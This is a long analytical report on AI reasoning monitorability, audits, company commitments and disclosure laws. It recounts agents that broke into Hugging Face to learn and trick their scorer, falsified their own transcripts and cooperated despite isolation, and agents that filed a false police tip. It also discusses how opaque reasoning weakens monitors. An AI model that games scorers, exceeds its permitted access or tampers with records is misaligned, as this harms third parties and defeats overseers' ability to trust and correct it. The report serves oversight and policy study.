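The game fits readable reasoning better than readable weights. If a model with readable weights needs 100 times as much computing, e is probably far above 2h, and if all companies build ordinary models, they won't feel they have lost anything. Readable reasoning requires a much smaller sacrifice. OpenAI said its models would lose only a little capability by reasoning at greater length. But a small difference in e can go with a large s if customers move to whichever model is slightly better or cheaper.

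An opinion column in Mint accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of starting a "more dangerous race" because he had decided this advantage was worth pursuing. The column infers his motive from what the company released. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra gained from looping or how many customers it won as a result.

Rivals could see part of what OpenAI had chosen, because the company published Astra's lower monitorability scores and news of its architecture leaked. Most customers could not see the lower monitorability or the architecture directly, because they read a model's answers and not its raw reasoning. They can reward a company for readable reasoning only if someone else tells them about it.

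Staff are better informed, and Dario Amodei thinks their choices put strong pressure on companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few had done so, those companies nearly always became much more interested in the practices. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead.

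Amodei gives no figures, and the story makes his own company look good, but others have seen the same fear of losing staff. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies worry their employees will decide they work for "the bad guys" and leave. Many employees are uneasy. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of staff at the leading laboratories. But a petition harms a company much less than resignations do, and this one was about the speed of AI development, not whether AI reasoning is readable.

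Competition has already undone at least one safety promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The −4 in the table represents this competitive pressure. The pledge did not concern readable reasoning, but a company that had promised to avoid looping could use the same argument to break its promise if its rivals used looping.

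### What companies have promised

Researchers at the leading laboratories agree more about readable reasoning than their employers' promises suggest. Several of them co-wrote the 2025 warning paper on the subject. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on that paper, Tomek Korbak said he was glad that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability in their system cards. However, reporting a monitorability score doesn't oblige a company to keep it high.

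OpenAI has done the most to measure monitorability and has also reported the clearest decline in it. In its November study, the company calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. On 9 October it wrote that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", in a note that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI thereby agreed that a commitment is needed, but it didn't set a limit that it could be shown to have exceeded.

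Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two senior researchers at Google DeepMind, wrote an essay called *The case for reasoning transparency*. Its summary on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes the company's essays on advanced AI, urges developers to strive to preserve that transparency, but the essay doesn't bind the company. Anthropic has said that it tries not to train on the chain of thought, although it has done so by accident several times. In November Amodei proposed five principles for AI laws: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. None of them specifically addresses readable reasoning, but testing and auditing could cover it.

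Some employees wanted a firmer rule. In the summer of 2026, workers at several AI companies discussed efforts to build models that could reason longer while writing down fewer steps, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building such models. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to it in a company channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written their own version, which asked companies to agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

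### A promise about results or about designs

Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, would prefer companies to promise a result. Under his proposal in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a company could use a model internally only if the model failed a test of its ability to commit sabotage. Researchers would give the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and try as hard as they could to get it to complete the side task without a monitor noticing. The monitor could use any interpretability tools that the company uses in practice.

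A company could then use looping, or even train on the chain of thought, as long as its monitoring still worked. If a model got past the monitor, the company could improve the monitor or undo the change that made the model harder to read. Hubinger thinks people who disagree about whether looping is dangerous could still agree on this test.

A commenter answered that companies should also promise not to train certain architectures at all, because by the time anyone can run Hubinger's test, the company has spent a great deal on the model and wants to use it. Staff would argue over whether the researchers had tried hard enough to bring out sabotage, and the pressure would always favour release. Going back to the old architecture would require another extremely expensive training run, so the company would probably settle for a little extra training to improve the score. The test would also cover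 only the kinds of sabotage researchers had thought of.

Hubinger replied that it is easier to get a design dropped from the next model once there is clear evidence that it does harm. The commenter feared that the evidence would come too late. Suppose models can do 10-minute tasks without writing anything down, and each new generation extends this by 20 percent for ordinary models and 40 percent for looped ones. After one generation the figures are 12 and 14 minutes, a gap that could easily be chance. After six they are about 30 and 75 minutes, but by then the company has built six generations of software and research around looping.

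Another participant suggested banning only architectures with no fixed limit on how many steps a model can take before it writes. Such a rule could be mathematically precise, and so easier to enforce. But it would allow Astra, if Pachocki's account of its depth is right, and it would not cover ordinary models that learn to write less.

The commenter who wanted a ban on certain architectures also suggested a weaker alternative. Companies would publish how monitorable their internal models are, and a third party would confirm the methods and the full results. Companies wouldn't have to agree on a passing score, so they would have less reason to manipulate the tests. In the repeated game, these reports would let each developer see within one round whether the other had switched to opaque models.

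Anthropic has made a similar case for verification in a proposal to slow AI development as a whole. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company wants laboratories to be able to verify that their rivals have stopped or slowed down, so that nobody can use an agreement to get ahead in secret. Verifying a promise about architecture could be harder, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, while sending numbers through the same layers twice takes a small change to the code.

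### Why companies hide written reasoning

Written reasoning is valuable to competitors, so companies have a reason to hide it even when they keep it readable for themselves. Competitors can use it in distillation, where a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher answers 17 × 24 with only "408", the student learns one answer. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, the student practises predicting each step and may learn a method that works for other numbers.

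The Chinese company DeepSeek measured how well this works in its 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained reasoning. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. DeepSeek trained another model of the same kind and size with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, and it solved 47 percent. So a company with access to a good model's reasoning can get better results by training a small model on that reasoning than by using reinforcement learning alone.

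DeepSeek was copying its own model, and it also let the public read R1's reasoning. Companies that charge for access to their models are more careful. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought and cited competitive advantage as one reason. It also wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that it hadn't trained to look acceptable. Hiding the raw reasoning may therefore help the company oversee its models, but it prevents outsiders from reading that reasoning.

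For an outside investigator, a summary of an AI's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text. Suppose a coding agent writes, "The test keeps failing, so I'll make the program recognize the test and return the expected answer." A summary might read, "Adjusting how the program handles certain inputs." This is true but leaves out the cheating. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, points out that third parties have few tools for checking whether such summaries match the full reasoning. It recommends giving businesses with critical uses, safety researchers and regulators more of the full reasoning.

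That seems feasible, because an investigator needs far less text than someone copying the model does. Someone examining the deletion of PocketOS's database would want the reasoning from one session, and a researcher testing for deception might want a few thousand examples, whereas DeepSeek used hundreds of thousands. A company could make wholesale copying difficult by limiting how much each outsider receives, although a determined competitor might collect small amounts through many accounts.

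Distillation gives companies another reason to prefer models that write out less of their reasoning. If a model does more of its reasoning in its layers, a competitor who obtains the chain of thought has less to copy. In the two-developer game, this would increase the benefit of opacity.

### Protecting weights and designs from auditors

A company has good reasons to guard its model's weights. Anyone who steals them has the whole model and can train away its safety behaviour, and the company can't get the copy back. But auditors rarely need their own copy. They can run tests on the company's computers while the company records what they do and limits how much data leaves the building. Those limits make theft harder because the weights take up hundreds of gigabytes.

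Those limits protect an idea much less well. "Run the layers twice" fits in a text message, and a skilled enough competitor could work out the rest. This explains why companies are nervous about telling auditors how their models are built, and it creates a problem for any promise about architecture.

The problem shows up in Anthropic's agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic offered METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. But it told its own employees not to share some information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. METR could learn a lot about how Anthropic's models behave and still be unable to confirm whether they use recurrent depth.

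A company could reveal less about its design and still let an auditor check the important point. Pachocki has already given the public a rough limit on Astra's depth. An auditor with access to the code could confirm the maximum number of layers that information passes through before each token, and publish that figure without describing the rest of the design. Competitors would learn little they couldn't already guess.

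OpenAI has also had difficulty deciding what outsiders may see. In July 2026 hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what people know about the attack comes from the agents' chains of thought, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI later ran a pilot in which embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems. METR said afterward that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

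On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's alignment tests; and Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability. Under the terms described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's six-person team will spend four months on several questions, including whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. This work comes closer than any system card to an independent check on readable reasoning.

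Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for those conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its report. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Readers may therefore learn that Apollo found the evidence convincing without being able to judge it themselves.

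thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's public promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The assessors have no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. If OpenAI set a limit on lost monitorability, these assessors would have no general duty to report that it had broken it.

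OpenAI temporarily asked the UK government's AI Security Institute to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's models, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The institute said that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. In one of its simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51 percent when it also read the full chain of thought. Under OpenAI's restriction, testers can't check whether another company's model would do better with the same reasoning.

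Outsiders can run most of OpenAI's monitorability tests because Guan and colleagues released them. But the tests require a model's full written reasoning, so an outsider can make full use of them only on an open-weight model or with the developer's help.

### Scores for disclosure

Companies have generally become more secretive, according to the *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere publish the index, which scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

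Changes to the index may explain some of the fall. The 2025 edition added new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages cover different sets of companies and questions. Even so, with an average score of 40, the companies left a great deal undisclosed.

These scores measure disclosure, not whether anyone can understand a model. A company could raise its score by publishing a full description of a looped architecture, even if that architecture made its model's reasoning harder to monitor. A company that built a weight-sparse model with clear circuits but kept everything about it secret could score close to zero.

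### Three dismissals at OpenAI

When a company keeps its designs secret, its employees may be the only people who know whether it keeps its promises. OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitorability before they joined the company, and Wang was a co-author. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's first report of the dismissals on 1 October.

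The firings followed an inquiry into the leak about Astra's architecture. A few weeks after The Information published its story, OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers in and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

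The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He says he removed company secrets from his proposal on readable reasoning before discussing it with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face logs, and that OpenAI had authorized the discussion.

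Wang says the only reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes an open letter in which they also denied being the source of The Information's story. Greenblatt denies it too. In the letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the monitorability of its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety experts. Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI fired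 them for pressing it on monitorability.

OpenAI rejects this. Its research leaders wrote in the company's 9 October note that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI forgives mistakes made in good faith, and that it has never fired anyone for speaking up. The spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI hasn't publicly described the larger breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

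The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence of a serious breach that it can't properly publish, and the researchers can't disprove an accusation that OpenAI hasn't spelled out. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sides with the researchers but accepts that OpenAI could have good legal and ethical reasons for saying so little.

Employees who remain have to decide what they can safely tell an auditor without knowing exactly what their colleagues did wrong. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns, while OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with such groups. The letter asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with them. For example, a written rule could let a researcher tell an auditor that a new model loops its layers but forbid her to explain how OpenAI trained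 it.

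## Audits, law and buyers

Outside scrutiny can change what a developer builds, as well as what the public learns about it. A company that expects an audit may make its system easier to inspect so that it can find faults before the auditor does. Or it may make the system harder to inspect, because an auditor can prove few faults in a system that nobody understands.

### A company, a regulator and a fine

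In *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, Lambin and Raizonville (2022) model this choice as a game. A company uses an algorithm that may cause harm without the company's knowledge, such as by unlawfully rejecting loan applicants. The company first decides how explainable to make the algorithm, meaning how easily people can detect its misconduct. It then decides how much to spend on checking and correcting the algorithm, which determines the probability p that it behaves properly.

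At the same time, the regulator decides how often to audit. It sees neither the explainability nor p. It audits with probability m, and an audit of a misbehaving algorithm finds the misconduct with probability η (the Greek letter eta). The company then pays a fine F. Altogether, it expects to pay:

cost of explainability + cost of compliance + (1 − p) × m × η × F

Explainability makes a company's faults easier to find, both for the company and for the auditor. This makes compliance cheaper, but it may also raise η.

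Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fine is $100 million and the regulator audits half the time. Reaching a probability p of good behaviour costs 25p² million dollars with an opaque algorithm and 22.5p² million with an explainable one. To keep the example simple, explainability itself costs nothing. If an audit finds misconduct 60 percent of the time when it is there, the company with the opaque algorithm expects to pay 25p² million dollars for good behaviour and 30(1 − p) million in fines. The total is lowest when p is 0.6. The other rows are calculated the same way.

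| Algorithm | Misconduct that audits find | Chance of misconduct | Compliance cost | Expected fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 60% | 40% | $9.0m | $12.0m | $21.0m |
| Explainable | 60% | 33% | $10.0m | $10.0m | $20.0m |
| Explainable | 80% | 11% | $17.8m | $4.4m | $22.2m |

If explainability doesn't help the auditor, the company saves $1 million by choosing it, and Lambin and Raizonville find that audits always encourage explainability in this case. But if explainability raises the auditor's success rate to 80 percent, the company saves $1.2 million by staying opaque, although its algorithm is then more than three times as likely to misbehave. Some companies would pay to make an algorithm harder to understand than it would have been without regulation, which Lambin and Raizonville call obfuscation.

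The 2012 argument assumed that an overseer can read whatever developers can read. XiXiDu found that reassuring, but in this game it is why the company doesn't make the system readable.

A bigger fine has mixed effects. In the two-developer game, a large enough penalty for opacity kept both models readable, but here the company pays only if the regulator proves misconduct. Raising the fine to $125 million would make the company in the example choose an explainable algorithm, because making sure it always behaves costs $22.5 million, less than the $23.4 million the company would expect to pay with an opaque one. But no developer can make sure that a language model always behaves, and Lambin and Raizonville find that firms may obfuscate if regulation is too strict.

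Lambin and Raizonville also ask what happens if companies must disclose how explainable their algorithms are before the regulator decides whom to audit. An audit of the opaque algorithm has a 24 percent chance of finding misconduct (0.4 × 0.6). An audit of the explainable one in the last row has only a 9 percent chance, so the regulator has less reason to audit it, and the company gains by showing that its algorithm is explainable. But if explainability reduced misconduct only to 35 percent, an audit would have a 28 percent chance of finding it (0.35 × 0.8), and the regulator would audit companies with explainable algorithms more often than those with opaque ones. Companies that foresaw this "regulatory opportunism" would invest less in explainability. In such cases, they suggest minimum standards for explainability, or no regulation at all, instead of audits.

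This is a theory about one firm, without data on how AI companies behave, but it suggests a remedy. In the game, a company benefits from opacity because it can't be fined for what the auditor can't prove. If it were also fined when it couldn't show how its system came to do something harmful, opacity would no longer lower the expected fine.

### Paying auditors

Good auditors need expensive tools and rare skills, and a government may not be able to tell them from bad ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models how a government could pay auditors. In the model, each auditor decides whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies see this decision before choosing whether to develop their systems safely. A good auditor loses 1 on each company it audits, because its methods cost more than the company pays. A bad auditor breaks even but catches no unsafe companies.

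Paying auditors for each violation they catch, which Bova calls Adversarial Incentives, can discourage good auditing. Suppose the reward is 3, a good audit costs 1, and it catches 60 percent of unsafe companies. If companies take risks regardless of the audit, the auditor earns 0.8 on average (0.6 × 3 − 1). But companies that expect a good audit will start to behave safely, which is the purpose of auditing them. The auditor then has nothing to catch and loses 1. Auditors stop investing in good methods, and the companies go back to taking risks.

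Bova instead recommends Vigilant Incentives, under which the government pays auditors unless it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. With an invented payment of 3, a good auditor whose companies behave safely earns 2. A bad auditor whose companies take risks earns 3 unless the government finds out. If the government discovers half of these failures, the bad auditor averages 1.5. If it discovers only a fifth, the bad auditor averages 2.4. In this example, good auditing earns more only if the government discovers more than a third of the failures.

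A government can do that only if it can investigate incidents and determine what the auditor could have seen. If nobody can reconstruct what an AI agent did, a careless auditor has little to fear, so the scheme works better for systems that leave a readable record.

Bova warns that auditors may slow companies down needlessly when the risks are low. Paying auditors also helped less in simulations with ten AI companies than in the main simulations, which had 50. Ten is more realistic, because few companies build the most advanced AI.

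### What an auditor can establish

An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers has black-box access. She can estimate how often a model misbehaves in conditions like those she tests. If she runs 1,000 tests and finds no violation, she can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent, because a higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95 percent of the time. An agent that does a million tasks a day could still commit almost 3,000 violations a day at that rate. The true rate could also be higher if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test.

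With logs and written reasoning, as in the PocketOS example, she can reconstruct what happened and often learn what the agent intended, including whether it knew it was breaking a rule. With the weights, she can also rerun the episode under changed conditions, or train a copy of the model to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show.

None of this explains why training produced the behaviour, so she also needs the developer's training records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants outsiders to answer after an incident, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fix addresses the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

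OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors cover several of these kinds of evidence. According to thezvi, the assessors can receive model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
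- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The last claim affects how reliable the others are, because if a model can plan without leaving readable reasoning, finding no attempts in the logs is much weaker evidence that it made none.

The terms of access also matter. In OpenAI's earlier pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the two organizations could not reveal on their own what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems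 affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### What the agents' reasoning added

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what written reasoning can add to a record of actions. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. OpenAI also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought.

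The agents' actions showed that roughly 1,200 of them were cooperating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The actions also showed agents trying to falsify the records of their own work. An investigator who saw only these actions might conclude that the agents were stealing the answers to their test and hiding the theft from people.

The reasoning suggested that many of the agents were instead looking for some way to get a passing score on tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached the answer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also called *Brief independent investigation*, writes that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They only rarely seemed motivated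 to deceive humans.

Agents that attack another company to pass a test are alarming whatever they believe. But OpenAI would respond differently to agents trying to fool a scorer than to agents trying to fool its staff. If the agents were trying to fool a scorer, OpenAI could start by removing impossible tasks and changing how it scores the rest. Agents determined to deceive people might sabotage those fixes too.

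The reasoning also showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent decided that another agent's conduct was malicious and stayed out of it, as shown in a passage that a commenter highlighted on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report. A log of actions alone would not show whether an agent had refused to join the attack or had never noticed the opportunity.

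Even without the chains of thought, the investigators could have learned a good deal about the agents' plans from their messages to one another. The reasoning may also have left things out. But these agents wrote openly about cheating even though they expected a scorer to read their transcripts. It isn't clear whether they expected the scorer to see their reasoning too.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, the recorded result of at least one command was false because an agent had substituted another command. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but says that a transcript might not reveal successful large-scale tampering.

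METR checked whether OpenAI had given it the relevant transcripts. On the first two visits, METR had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR described the limits of this selection in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents whose transcripts it had were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

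If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, they contained about 2 billion words, which would take one person 65 years to read full-time, so METR had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search the text and report back. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and METR expects that others remain. Part of the audit therefore depended on an OpenAI model's reading of OpenAI's records. GPT-6 Astra often writes much less, so an audit of it would involve less reading but might also find less.

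### The limits of an invitation

The investigators couldn't run the main model involved in the attack, an internal one that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so they couldn't replay an episode with a different instruction to see what changed. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

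OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to METR's conclusions.

METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to do the analysis. METR says its investigators worried, while negotiating the text, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an auditor that needs an invitation has a reason to be gentle, and neither of Bova's payment schemes would remove that reason.

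The LessWrong commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. The commenter suggested that if companies won't grant this access, the law should require them to accept an investigation after any sufficiently severe incident.

### What the rules require

When CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* appeared in September 2026, no general US law required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hadn't yet caused concrete harm. State laws, European law and a voluntary accord fill part of the gap.

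| Rule | What developers must provide | Inspectable system? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published risk assessments, incident reports | No | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports | No | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents; also tests and incident reports for the riskiest models | No | Since August 2025 |
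| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Documents, tests, automatic logs | In part | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | No | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |

California's law requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to disclose how they assess certain risks, including the risk that their technology escapes human control. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of any covered company's revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

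The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring AI systems that can be inspected. Developers of AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, must design it to record events automatically and to let the businesses using it interpret its output and use it appropriately. A developer might meet the interpretation requirement with clear instructions and an explanation of each score, even if no one can read the model's weights. The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

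The same act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through the developer's programming interface or by other means, including the source code. This gives auditors real access, but the developer doesn't have to build a model that they could explain.

Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord. The accord promises an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court. According to thezvi, OpenAI presents its November agreements with assessors as fulfilling the accord.

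California legislators have also considered rules for auditors. An early version of the bill SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models under state supervision and given the developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. An early version of AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Certification would give developers a reason to seek an audit, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. A register that recorded serious problems that auditors missed would help counter this, much as Bova's scheme withholds payment for such misses.

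### Reports without evidence

A duty to report incidents can have the same unwanted effect as the audits in Lambin and Raizonville's game. A developer that can read its agents' reasoning will discover more misconduct, and so have more to report, than one whose agents write down almost none of their reasoning. If the public judges companies by the number of reports, the more transparent company will look worse.

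A duty to preserve evidence would reduce this problem. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but not to keep particular evidence or carry out a particular investigation. Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. At the estimated two million tokens each, all 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation would take about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Protecting customers' privacy is a better reason to delete records, but it doesn't apply to a company's own tests.

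Existing consumer law might help against false claims of transparency. CNA notes that the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that make inaccurate claims about their safeguards. A company doesn't have to promise that people can monitor its model's reasoning, but if it does so knowing the promise is false, the commission may take action against it.

Congress could go further after the November elections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks large majorities might support mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted in favour, overriding a presidential veto would take up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Whistleblower protection could help employees who know that a company has broken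 a promise about its model's design, but it wouldn't by itself oblige the company to make that promise.

Proposals to protect readable reasoning would have to go beyond disclosure. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) argues that monitoring a system's chain of thought could become more important for public safety and national security as AI does higher-stakes work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) explains why publishing more documents may not be enough. Disclosure can overcome a company's secrecy but not the strongest forms of opacity, which come from the gap in ability between an AI system and its overseers.

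### Accountability and the limits of explanation

*Suspicious Minds* (Winter 2026, with Cullen O'Keefe) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers should not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. The article opens with the incidents of summer 2026, which include the Hugging Face attack and a false tip that Anthropic agents submitted to a real police department.

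The Hugging Face case shows how transparency could matter in court. If an AI agent commits what would be a crime, the Justice Department could argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed it. Prosecutors would want to know what warnings the company's staff could have read, and when. Transcripts in which agents discuss attacking another company are good evidence of such warnings. If the agents had written nothing, the company could more plausibly claim that it had no warning, which would help protect the people who chose to make the system opaque.

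*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. Readable reasoning would help people check whether agents do so, because many laws depend on what someone knew or intended. For example, an agent that sends a false tip by mistake has a different fault from one that knows the tip is false.

An older essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional expresses doubt that regulators will ever get the explanations they want. It compares neural networks to market economies and biological evolution, which produce order that nobody designed. It also draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that some systems can't be predicted without running every step, even when their rules are completely known. Access to every weight of a neural network might therefore not yield a shorter explanation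 of its behaviour that people can understand. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has likewise suggested that many of a network's features may be so rare that researchers can never isolate them.

The essay concludes that rules that "expect perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well". It also describes a likely trade-off between a network's power and how well people can interpret it. If so, a law that required a full explanation of every model would in effect ban the most capable ones.

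This is a good objection to demanding full explanations, but accountability usually requires much less. A court can decide whether a driver was reckless without understanding her neurons. METR established why hundreds of agents had joined an attack without explaining their weights. Even if a whole system is irreducible, people may be able to learn whether it knew an action was forbidden.

*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) argues that interpretability can expose dangerous structures inside a model but doesn't by itself settle whether a company should use it. The paper also argues that in some fields, systems can be useful even when people only partly understand how they work. A regulator could accept such a system if tests showed that it was reliable and the developer could still investigate its failures. The regulator would have less reason to accept an opaque model whose developer keeps no usable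 record of what the model did.

### What buyers ask for

Customers, especially businesses that must justify their decisions, could reward transparency even without these rules. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given people affected by automated decisions, such as those on credit or benefits, a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A bank that can't explain its AI system's decisions therefore has a legal problem itself.

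However, the bank can often solve this problem by using an opaque language model only to extract facts and then deciding by simple rules. Regulation then makes the bank's decision inspectable, but it doesn't press the developer to make the model's weights inspectable, because the developer can keep the bank as a customer without changing anything.

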